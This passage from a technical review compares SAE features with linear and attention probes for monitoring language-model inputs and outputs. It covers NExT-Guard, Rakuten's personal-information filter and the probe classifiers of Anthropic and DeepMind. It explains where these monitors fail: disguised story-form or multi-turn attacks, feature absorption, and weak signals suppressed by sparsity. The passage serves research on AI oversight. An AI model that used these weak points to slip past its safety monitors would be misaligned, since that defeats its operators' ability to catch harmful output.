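Adding SAE probes to the toolkit did not meaningfully improve average performance when data was scarce or imbalanced. Validation data would have been misleading under label noise and covariate shift, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe showed no overall advantage with noisy labels, and it often generalised worse under covariate shift. The covariate-shift test is the most relevant to moderation, but it covers only eight datasets, with 300 test examples each.

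### When simpler methods matched the case studies

SAE probes could still be worth using if they revealed things that other methods miss. Kantamneni and colleagues found several promising cases, then looked for simpler methods that could do the same. In one case, which compared human and AI-written texts, an ordinary probe exposed the same punctuation cue that an SAE feature had.

Another case concerned CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature fired on many sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked ungrammatical. The researchers also found such sentences using ordinary logistic regression on raw activations. They then asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the dataset's label for 25% of them.

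This case also produced one of the better results for features. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was more accurate than a probe with 128 features, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on raw activations. This is probably because a detector with one feature has little capacity to fit labelling errors. On the full set of corrected labels, however, these classifiers were all about equally accurate. Using features may therefore help to find labelling errors without producing a better detector overall.

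The remaining case was about information spread over many tokens. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the standard methods on just 2.2% of the tasks in this comparison. When max pooling gave them access to every token, the figure rose to 19.6%. But the standard methods were still reading only the last token, so the researchers gave them a better way to use the whole text. An attention probe learns one direction, q, for deciding which tokens matter and another, v, for scoring them:

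score = Σ a_t (v · h_t), a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_s exp(q · h_s)

Here h_t is the activation for token t. The weights a_t add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average in which a few tokens with large weights can dominate. When this probe was added to the toolkit and both sides could use either the last token or the whole text, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent gain came from comparing a method that used the whole text with methods that did not.

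### The favourable results of Gallifant and colleagues

The same difference complicates the most positive academic results. For multilingual toxicity detection, Gallifant and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.85–0.90 with the full set of features and 0.80–0.85 with a probe on raw activations. But their classifier used features from every token, while the probe read only the last one, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out. In their own tests, Kantamneni and colleagues found that reducing each feature to a yes or no, as Gallifant and colleagues did, made no significant difference.

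The better scores might therefore come from reading the whole text rather than from the SAE. Testing an attention probe on the same data would help settle this. The raw-activation probe was also more consistent across languages and layers, though it never matched the features' best scores.

Gallifant and colleagues suggest that whether feature-based detectors beat simpler probes may depend on the task, and that using every feature may preserve signals that a small selection misses. This is plausible for toxicity, which takes many forms in many languages. But when they trained on English and tested on other languages, F1 was 15–20% lower than when they trained on the target language.

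They also tried to predict whether the chat version of Gemma 2 9B would answer a factual question correctly. Features from the much smaller Gemma 2 2B predicted this almost as well as the larger model's own features, and sometimes better. With the correct background text in the prompt, F1 exceeded 0.80, and the feature classifiers generally beat probes on raw activations. Performance dropped by about 20% when they removed or swapped the background text. An operator might be able to monitor a large model with features from a smaller one, but this experiment predicted wrong answers rather than harmful ones.

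These results show that features can make good classifier inputs and can beat a last-token probe, but not that they beat the best simple probe, which an operator choosing between the two needs to know. The ranking can also change with the task. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, got a contrary result when it used SAE probes to detect personal information.

### DeepMind's change of priorities

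After their experiment, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give less priority to fundamental SAE research. They found the probing results disheartening but said these would not have justified the change on their own. Other groups had also reported disappointing results from using SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge from models, and simpler methods had beaten SAEs at steering on the AxBench benchmark. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

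The researchers argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should be easier to find tasks on which they beat simple methods. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs. Their team planned to work instead on comparing versions of a model, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

They still expected SAEs to help with exploring unexplained model behaviour and finding flaws in datasets, and said they might return to the subject if some of the main problems were solved. In the same year, Google DeepMind also released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of SAEs. More practically for a moderator, they were enthusiastic about linear probes, which they thought developers could already use to monitor unsafe behaviour with little compute.

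### Does probing test the features themselves?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to judging SAEs by the experiment. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable features, with nothing missing, a sparse probe on those features might not generalise much better than a linear probe. He thought the experiment instead tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If that idea is wrong, the failure is stronger evidence against this use of interpretability in general than against SAEs.

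Neel Nanda, a co-author of both the DeepMind study and the 113-task comparison, replied to Marks that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. If linear probes work and SAEs do not, he said, "that is still a knock against SAEs". He would have been satisfied if SAEs had scored slightly lower than probes, but he took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

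The two positions are partly about different claims. The DeepMind and 113-task results are direct evidence against choosing an SAE probe over a linear probe, and Marks's objection does not change that. The results also count against the claim that using only a few features makes a detector more robust. But a low probing score is only indirect evidence about how well the features describe the model's internal concepts.

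Synthetic data can help here because researchers know the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features. The best SAE design detected the true features with an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes trained on the correct labels. Each target was a true feature, so at least in this setting, the gap came from the SAEs and not from a vague concept such as harmful intent. This supports Nanda's side. However, the artificial activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and real activations may not be so simple.

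*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the same synthetic data to test whether SAEs with better sparse-probing scores also have better features. Across 35 SAEs of five designs, they generally did. When the target depended on features the SAE could represent, the rank correlation between probing score and match to the true features was mostly between 0.5 and 0.9, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the SAEs identically. Probing scores are therefore some evidence of how well an SAE decomposes activations.

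High probing scores can still be misleading. With 16 features, almost every trained SAE detected individual true features with over 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between its directions and the true ones ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin also cites *Sanity checks for sparse autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026), in which random features matched trained SAEs at sparse probing. If random features can do that, a good probing score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

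Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features, for example by removing those that respond to an irrelevant cue. He and his co-authors had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the gender-related features without using labelled examples of gender. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on the same task, which made the result less impressive.

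Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar under covariate shift. They had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their labels were to the task, then dropped the least relevant. Going from eight features to one raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, small gains compared with the loss caused by the shift. Misleading features were therefore part of the problem, but some relevant features also stopped working on the new texts, such as the "living room" feature that failed in French.

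### Newer autoencoders and very few examples

Better SAEs might eventually close the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B to compare eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant. The most recent, the Matryoshka SAE, learns nested groups of features and trains each group to reconstruct the activation on its own. The F1 of 0.88 on the synthetic data came from a version of this design and was still well below the linear probes' score.

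Small improvements are also hard to measure. Chanin examined six common tests of SAE quality and found that the one based on the 113 tasks was the most reliable. It could distinguish very different SAEs but could not reliably separate four variants of the Matryoshka design. On several of the other tests, the apparent winner changed with the random seed used to train the SAEs. Showing that a new design makes a better detector therefore requires several training runs and a direct comparison with a linear probe.

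Features might also help when an operator has only a handful of harmful examples, since an SAE learns its concepts without labels. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested several kinds of probes, including linear, SAE and attention probes, using 1–10 positive examples. The tasks were detecting spam with Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers with Llama 3.3 70B.

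Adding many negative examples, which are usually easy to collect, helped more than keeping the two classes balanced. The extra negatives raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. For spam, doubling the positive examples with a language model raised the AUC by 0.026, roughly as much as doubling them with real ones. Neither method requires an SAE, which weakens the case for using features when examples are scarce.

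SAE probes kept improving when synthetic examples brought the positive set to 10 or 20 times its original size, while the gains for linear probes levelled off and some simpler probes got much worse. Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is an easy concept for a modern language model. A rarer or subtler kind of harm would probably be harder to imitate. Some of the generated emails were also very similar to one another.

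## Can features monitor text as it is written, and are they used in products?

The detectors in the comparisons above mostly scored complete texts. A chatbot usually displays its reply while writing it, so a detector that waits for the end may flag harmful text only after the user has read it. Researchers have built feature-based monitors that work during generation, but these are still prototypes. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a product that uses features to filter for personal information in users' messages. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described larger monitoring systems, which use probes on raw activations rather than features.

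### Why an activation monitor can keep up with the text

A language model processes a prompt in one pass, called prefill, and then writes its reply one token at a time, called decode. In both phases, attention only looks backwards. The activation for token t depends on that token and the ones before it:

h_t = g(x_1, …, x_t)

A token's activation depends only on that token and those before it, so the fiftieth token of a reply has the same activation whether the model has just written it or is processing the finished reply as input. Mallagundla and Patel use this to train monitors with little compute. They pass finished, labelled conversations through the model in prefill, train a small detector on the resulting activations, and run the same detector during decode. The detector must also ignore later tokens, because they don't exist yet during decode. The model computes a token's activation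 when it processes that token to choose the next one, so the monitor runs at most one token behind the text.

An activation monitor uses numbers that the chatbot has already computed, while a separate guard model has to run the same text through its own layers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a guard takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

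An SAE probe takes more compute than a linear probe because it also computes feature strengths. For an SAE with 32,768 features and activations of 4,096 numbers, the encoder needs about 270 million operations per token, or about 3% of the compute for that small guard. If the detector uses a fixed set of features, the operator can often run only the encoder rows for those features. Mallagundla and Patel needed 3.84 million encoder weights for their 1,500 features on Gemma 3 4B, compared with 839 million for the ten complete SAEs. This shortcut doesn't work for SAEs that keep only the strongest features on each token, because they have to compute every feature to find the strongest.

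Training such a monitor is harder than running it, because labels usually apply to a whole exchange. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to explain how to make a weapon. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token's loss a weight:

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

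Here z̄_t is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If the score is −4 in the opening paragraph and +3 in the instructions, each token in the opening gets less than a thousandth of the weight of one in the instructions. The probe can then score the opening as harmless while adding almost nothing to the training loss. In a harmless reply, most of the weight falls on any confident false alarm, which suits a live monitor because one false alarm can stop the whole reply. Probes trained with both the averaging and the weighting let through the fewest attacks, and probes trained with neither let through the most. The experiment used raw activations, but developers could train an SAE probe with the same loss.

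### Stopping a harmful reply partway through

Another way to avoid labelling individual tokens is to choose features using whole texts and then monitor those features token by token. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, published in March, did this with Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a guard model that normally judges a finished text. They ran safe and unsafe samples through the guard and an SAE, applied max pooling, and gave every feature j a score:

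s_j = (μ_unsafe − μ_safe) / (σ_unsafe + σ_safe)

The numerator is the same difference in average strength that Kantamneni and colleagues used to choose features. Dividing by the sum of the two standard deviations lowers the score of a feature whose strength varies widely. For example, a feature with averages of 3 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5 scores 1.25. If the standard deviations were 6 and 4 instead, it would score 0.25.

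Fang and colleagues typically keep the 32 features with the highest scores. While a reply is being written, the monitor multiplies each feature's current strength by its score, adds up the results, and stops the reply if the total passes a threshold. They call the method training-free because it trains no classifier, but it still needs texts labelled safe or unsafe.

On three sets of user prompts, the monitor's average F1 was 90.8%, compared with 84.4% for the best streaming guard and 88.6% for the best guard that waits for the whole text. The monitor's lead looked larger on model responses. The table compares the monitor with the streaming guard and the whole-text guard that had the highest averages.

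| Response dataset | NExT-Guard | Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream | Qwen3Guard-4B-Gen (whole text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 88.8% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| BeaverTails | 81.2% | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Aegis2.0 | 82.9% | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| Average | 84.3% | 77.0% | 78.0% |

NExT-Guard's advantage on responses comes entirely from SafeRLHF. Averaged over the other two datasets, it scores about 82%, compared with 84% for the streaming guard and 85% for the whole-text guard. This may be because the datasets are labeled using different standards for what counts as unsafe. Fang and colleagues chose their features using the training portions of existing safety datasets, so if SafeRLHF was among them, the features may have fitted its labels better than a ready-made guard could.

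The monitor timed its interventions well. Human annotators marked the unsafe tokens in 300 responses, chosen because the unsafe parts were easy to locate. NExT-Guard tended to intervene close to the first marked token, while two streaming guards often intervened before anything unsafe had appeared. A guard that intervenes too early may still classify the whole reply correctly, but it could also cut off harmless replies that begin with a sensitive word.

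The main comparison doesn't include a linear probe on the same activations, so it doesn't show whether the SAE was needed. The main version also runs an 8-billion-parameter guard alongside the chatbot, which takes at least as much compute as running that guard in the usual way. An operator might be able to avoid running a separate guard by reading the features from the chatbot itself. In an additional test, features from the middle or later layers of Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model without safety training, gave an F1 between 80% and 85% on the datasets tested.

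### Labelling topics during generation

Mallagundla and Patel propose TopicScope, a monitor that labels each token by topic. A company could use it to notice when a billing assistant starts giving legal advice. The training data came from a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which wrote 10,000 pairs of prompts and responses on seven business topics, including law, finance and healthcare, and marked the passages that belonged to each topic. Most pairs covered several topics. In a quarter of those, the response changed topic without a phrase such as "on a separate note", so a detector could not rely on such phrases.

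Mallagundla and Patel used Gemma 3 1B and 4B, with SAEs at the last ten layers of each model. They kept 150 of the 16,384 features in each layer and fed the resulting 1,500 inputs per token to three types of small neural network that take earlier tokens into account. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the seven topics.

Using the topic labels to choose the features gave a macro-F1 between 94.9% and 96.8% on new synthetic texts. Choosing the features with the highest total strength worked less well, perhaps because features that are often active are not always tied to the topic. With this method, one detector on the 4B model fell to 87.4%.

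The next test used the Gemma models' own replies to 1,000 prompts. With features chosen by topic label or separately for each token, the detectors assigned 90–98% of the tokens to a topic the prompt had asked about. The tokens in these replies had no labels, so the result shows that the detectors' answers were plausible, but not that the detectors switched topics in the right places.

Mallagundla and Patel also edited the test responses by adding jokes or small talk, removing a topic, or changing the order of the passages. Macro-F1 fell by at most 5 percentage points. But the detectors had no label for text outside the seven topics, so they labelled most of the jokes and small talk as general news. For one detector, this cut the precision of the news label from 84% to 61%. A moderator would need an "other" label, because unwanted text will often not fit any of the listed topics.

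To find out whether the SAE helped, they trained the same kinds of detector on raw activations. These detectors were about as accurate, with macro-F1 scores of 94.9–97.5%, and in most cases worked at least as well on the models' own replies. But the raw-activation detectors were several times larger. On Gemma 3 4B, they had 7.6–20.7 million parameters, compared with 1.4–3.6 million for detectors that used a fixed set of features.

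The feature-based detectors are smaller because they take in 1,500 selected features rather than the 25,600 numbers in the raw activations from ten layers. Mallagundla and Patel's main comparison doesn't include a detector that compresses the raw activations to 1,500 numbers, which might be just as small and accurate. The size advantage also disappears when the strongest features are selected separately for each token. This method produced the most accurate feature-based detectors, but they had 14.9–42.5 million parameters, more than the corresponding raw-activation detectors.

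### Detecting harm without harmful examples

NExT-Guard and TopicScope both need examples of what they are supposed to detect. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (September 2026), Chen, Kur and colleagues tested detectors that learn only from safe text and flag whatever looks unusual. These detectors might catch a new kind of harm before anyone has collected examples of it. However, they score the last token of a finished response, so they do not monitor text during generation.

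The simpler detector first groups safe texts into clusters with similar feature strengths. It then keeps the features that are active most often across all the safe texts. To score a new response, it finds the nearest cluster and measures how far the response is from the cluster's centre:

score = Σ |f_j − μ_j|

The sum covers only the kept features, and μ_j is the average strength of feature j in the cluster. This should work if similar texts share most of their active features, because each cluster then varies in only a few ways. For Llama 3 8B, whose SAE had 16,384 features, 22 dimensions explained 90% of the variation in the median cluster's most frequently active features.

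Chen and colleagues used about 206,000 safe examples for each of six models and tested the detectors on harmful requests, toxic language and jailbreak attacks. The simpler detector's AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a linear probe trained with labelled unsafe examples. At a false-positive rate of 5% on the five larger models, the detector caught 26–68% of the unsafe responses, while the probe caught more than 90%.

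The SAE made little difference to the best unsupervised results. Averaged over the five larger models, the simpler detector had an AUC of 0.904, and a more elaborate version that adapted the SAE to each cluster had 0.909. A standard statistical model of the raw activations, which also learned only from safe text, had 0.903.

A detector that treats unfamiliar text as suspicious can flag harmless text. When Chen and colleagues added harmless examples from two new sources, the simpler detector's AUC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. On three of the six models, the AUC was below 0.5, which means the detector usually ranked harmless responses as more suspicious than harmful ones.

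They corrected this by adjusting the scores in each cluster with 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. The AUC rose to at least 0.96 for both detectors, and the elaborate version slightly outperformed the linear probe on all six models. This is a good result for features, but the adjustment requires samples of both the new harmless text and harmful text, and an operator facing a completely new kind of harm would not have the harmful samples.

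### Rakuten's filter for personal information

Rakuten wanted to remove personal information from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. The filter had to work in English and Japanese, cost little enough to run on every message, and miss as little personal information as possible. Rakuten developed it with Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Because real personal information is sensitive, they could train the filter only on synthetic messages, and Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's real messages while designing it.

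The filter runs Llama 3.1 8B as a side model, separate from the model that answers the user. The developers trained an SAE with 32,768 features on a middle layer of the side model, using English and Japanese text. They split messages into chunks of at most 128 tokens and trained a classifier to label each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none. The best classifier on the features was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

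They compared it with classifiers on raw activations, attention probes, and DeBERTa, a much smaller language model they had fine-tuned for the task. One test set resembled the synthetic training data, another included synthetic messages designed to look more like real ones, and the third contained real messages from Rakuten's users. The main measure was recall, calculated over complete items such as an address. An exact match required the filter to mark precisely the right tokens, and a partial match required it to mark at least half of them.

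The feature-based classifier had higher recall than all the probes on raw activations, and its performance fell less from synthetic to real messages. The difference was greatest against the simpler probes. Attention probes came closer, but they still did worse on real messages, even after the developers tried many settings.

The developers also compared the filter with language models prompted to find the personal information. The filter had an F1 of 96%, while Llama 3.1 8B, the model the filter uses internally, reached only 51% when prompted. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 were about as accurate as the filter but cost about 10 and 500 times as much, respectively. Most of this saving comes from using a small model and not having to generate an answer, rather than from the SAE, so a classifier on the side model's raw activations would cost about the same as the filter.

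The fine-tuned DeBERTa model did as well as the features on exact matches and better on partial ones. On these results, a company that only wants to find personal information would be better off with DeBERTa. Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is sometimes better, but argues that a company already running the side model can add more probes at little cost without disturbing the existing ones. Probes on raw activations share this advantage, but SAE probes also come with feature labels, which can help developers check whether a detector relies on irrelevant cues.

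The results surprised the developers, who knew that earlier studies had mostly found no advantage for SAE probes. They suggest four possible reasons:

- The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the changes tested in earlier studies.
- Their SAE had 8 features for every number in the activation, while most earlier ones had 32. A larger SAE may split one concept across several features, which could make a probe trained on little data less reliable on new text.
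- The filter labels individual tokens, while the main earlier studies classified whole prompts.
- Much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support.

The last explanation has some support. On synthetic data, the feature-based classifier beat the raw-activation one in Japanese and in the mixed-language test, but not in English alone. But the Japanese test used a different version of Llama and a different SAE, so language may not have been the only cause.

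Rakuten deployed the filter, which Goodfire describes as the first known use of SAEs by a business to monitor a language model's inputs or outputs. This is evidence that features can work in a product, but Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, and outsiders cannot repeat the most important test because the real messages are private. The task may also be easier than detecting harmful intent, since a phone number or email address can often be recognised from a few tokens. Goodfire itself advises against using an SAE when the target concept is known in advance, in a practical guide published in September 2026 that Mallagundla and Patel cite.

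### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind use

Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe on the model's raw activations, which scores every exchange as the reply is being written, and its second is a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. When the probe passes an exchange on, the final score is a weighted sum of the two:

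z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Anthropic tested the system in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, a trial that scores real traffic, normally without affecting users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% overall. For a service with 100,000 exchanges a day, those rates would mean about 5,500 closer checks and 50 refusals. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

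On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, the probe let through almost as few attacks as the separate classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked much better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, attackers found one serious weakness in the complete system but no method that worked on all eight target questions.

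Earlier tests reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog also suggested that monitors could reuse a model's computation. The best method added only one layer's worth of computation and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% to the computation. The blog recommended testing the method against attackers who adapt to it before relying on this result.

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in publicly available versions of Gemini. In the research behind them, Kramár and colleagues used raw activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes score only the user's prompt, and the researchers leave monitoring the model's replies for future work.

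The main measure was a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe's error rate was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to judge the requests, but the probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much. Despite its low overall error rate, the probe missed 42% of the attacks that an AI model had disguised as stories and 26% of those spread over several turns of conversation. Flash missed 21% and 14%, respectively.

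As in Anthropic's system, combining the methods helped. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the uncertain cases to Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the error bars were wide.

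## Why can a feature miss what its label says it detects?

Labellers describe a feature using text on which it fired and rarely search for text on which it should have fired but did not. A feature labelled "harmful requests" may therefore fire only on harmful requests and still miss half of them. Moderators can easily overlook these misses because, unlike false alarms, the missed requests do not appear among the flagged texts.

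### Silence on text that fits the label

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features miss. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it, including the ten that activated it most strongly, and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar passages. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activated it.

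The researchers kept feature labels out of the prompt. In early trials, adding an automatically written label made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general. For example, a feature that fires only on fake parcel notices might be labeled "scam emails", so a moderator would expect it to catch fake invoices too.

In an SAE with 1 million features for Gemma 2 2B, most features did well when tested on new passages meant to activate them. But of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new passages were fair tests, human judges compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with real examples of that feature. The judges rated 79% of these passages indistinguishable from the examples,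 compared with 83% of passages that had activated the feature.

Larger SAEs had lower sensitivity. The average was 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 for those with 1 million, so the miss rate roughly doubled. SAEs with more active features per token had higher sensitivity, which gives a moderator another reason to choose a less sparse SAE.

These averages may be too optimistic for moderation. Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features for rare dangers could easily fall below that limit. The test passages also resembled each feature's own examples, whereas someone trying to evade a filter would avoid typical wording.

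### One concept split across several features

Sometimes a feature misses text because another feature covers part of the same concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this using the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found separate features for words beginning with lowercase "l" and capital "L". A detector that used only the lowercase feature would miss "Louise".

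Researchers call this feature splitting. It does little harm if the developer finds all the split features. One way to find them is to add features to a small probe one at a time and check how much its F1 score rises. Chanin and colleagues counted a gain of more than 0.03 as a sign of a split.

Broad concepts can be much harder to reassemble from separate features. In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) looked for the best single feature for toxicity in an SAE for Llama 3 8B. It classified only 69% of the texts correctly, and when they removed it, the next-best feature did about as well. For some kinds of personal information, such as usernames and phone numbers, they needed more than 750 ordinary features to match one feature trained specifically for the concept.

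### General features absorbed by specific ones

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, because the general feature still exists and seems to work. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fired on most words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead.

The model still used the information about the first letter, but the "short" feature supplied part of it in place of the general "starts with S" feature. When the researchers set the "short" feature to zero, the model became much less likely to name the correct letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature, setting that feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

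The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one:

h = s + w

Here s means "starts with S" and w stands for the word itself. Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can lower its penalty by learning one feature that points along s + w, just as a single purple feature had a lower penalty than separate red and blue features. The general S feature then has to stay inactive on "short", because otherwise the copy would contain s twice.

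In synthetic data, Chanin and colleagues found absorption when one concept occurred only together with another, but not when the concepts occurred independently. Many harmful topics have this kind of hierarchy. For example, a feature for chemical weapons might fail to activate on "sarin" if the SAE also had a sarin feature. The examples that most strongly activated the chemical weapons feature would all concern chemical weapons, so a person reading them would not notice the gap.

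Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, and larger and sparser SAEs had more of it. The measure used probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where the general feature fires weakly or several specific features take over together.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by changing the training loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, arranged 65,536 features in nested groups, the smallest containing the first 2,048. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the groups:

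L = Σ_m ‖h − ĥ_m‖²

ĥ_m is the copy made from the first m features alone. If the S feature is among the first 2,048 and the "short" feature is not, the smallest group can reproduce the S direction only if the S feature fires on "short". This makes it costly for the S feature to leave the job to a more specific one.

With an average of 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE of the same size. It also needed one feature per letter instead of three. But it explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

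Tian and colleagues found that the sensitivity of these SAEs also fell as the SAEs got larger. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will reappear in another training run. An operator who retrains the SAE would have to find and test the features again.

Sparsity can also have the opposite effect and favour the general feature over the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when this saves the SAE the most. They give each specific concept the direction v + αr_i, where v is common to the whole family and r_i is unique to the concept. If k concepts occur together, specific features can copy the activation exactly at a penalty of λk. The general feature alone has a penalty of λ but leaves an error of α²k. It is therefore at least as cheap when

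λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With λ = 1 and α² = 0.6, the loss for two concepts is 2 with specific features and 2.2 with the general one. For four concepts, the loss is 4 with specific features and 3.4 with the general one, so the general feature now gives the lower loss. An SAE trained on many such combinations might learn a feature for poisons but none for a particular poison. In experiments on synthetic data, trained SAEs switched between specific and general features roughly where the formula predicts in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from a real model, Pythia-160m, is about the features' directions and does not show how many texts they miss.

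### How the L1 penalty shrinks weak signals

An SAE with an L1 penalty pays for every unit of feature strength, so it tends to make features weaker than they should be. Suppose an activation contains a single concept with a true strength of g, and the SAE gives the matching feature a strength of a. If the feature's direction has length one, the loss is

L = (g − a)² + λa

The derivative with respect to a is −2(g − a) + λ. Setting it to zero gives

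a = g − λ/2

When g is below λ/2, this would be negative, so the best allowed strength is zero. With λ = 2, the SAE subtracts 1 from every signal:

| True strength | Best strength for the SAE | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10% |
| 3 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 100% |

For the weakest signal, activating the feature at the correct strength of 0.8 would add a penalty of 1.6, while leaving it at zero adds only 0.64 in reconstruction error. The loss is therefore lowest when the feature stays at zero, even though the concept is present.

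A detector with one feature can still detect the signals in the first two rows of the table if the developer lowers the threshold, because subtracting 1 from every strength doesn't change their order. But no threshold can recover the third signal, which is now identical to the signal from text without the concept. A vague or disguised request might well produce such a weak signal.

In L1-trained SAEs for Pythia-70m, a very small open model, the copies were on average only 84–89% as long as the original activations at five of the six layers. Retraining the decoder without the penalty, together with a scaling factor for each feature, reduced the reconstruction error by about 9%. However, this repair does not change when features fire, so it does not help a feature that fails to fire when it should.

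An L0 penalty avoids the shrinkage because it is the same for an active feature at any strength, but it can still remove weak signals. In the same example, activating the feature adds λ to the loss and leaving it at zero adds g², so activating it gives a lower loss only if g is greater than √λ. With λ = 2, the threshold is about 1.41, so the feature stays at zero for the signal of 0.8.

### Concepts without a feature of their own

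An SAE may also have no feature for the concept a moderator cares about. Härle and colleagues note that training without labels cannot guarantee one, and they cite a study in which SAEs trained on the same data learned different features. Rare concepts can be missing, as some London boroughs were from Claude 3 Sonnet's SAE. Harmful intent is a less clear case because, as Smith and colleagues point out, the model may not represent it as a single concept.

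Training the SAE on more relevant text can help, as Anthropic's biology data and Google DeepMind's chats did, but it still leaves the choice of features to the SAE. G-SAE, the method that Härle and colleagues propose, reserves a feature for each concept that the developers have labelled. It limits feature strengths to between 0 and 1 and adds a second term to the reconstruction loss:

L_label = −(1/C) Σ [y_i log f_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − f_i)]

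C is the number of labelled concepts, f_i is the strength of the feature reserved for concept i, and y_i is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. For a toxic text, a toxicity feature at 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one at 0.1 adds about 2.3.

The table shows how accurately the best single feature detected each kind of concept.

| Concept | Ordinary SAE | G-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 69% | 78% |
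| Shakespearean style | 69% | 89% |
| Personal information (average of 24 types) | 71% | 91% |

Toxicity improved least, perhaps because it covers several concepts. Härle and colleagues suggest labelling narrower concepts, such as hate speech and profanity, separately. The reserved features also fired weakly on related concepts.

Unlike an ordinary SAE, G-SAE needs labels, and labelling a large number of concepts would quickly become impractical. Each reserved feature also works much like a linear probe, so the comparison with an ordinary SAE does not show whether G-SAE detects anything that a linear probe trained on the same labels would miss.

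The features miss some information because the SAE leaves it in the reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues' extra classifier can recover part of this information, but that part has no feature labels.

### A topic is not the same as harm

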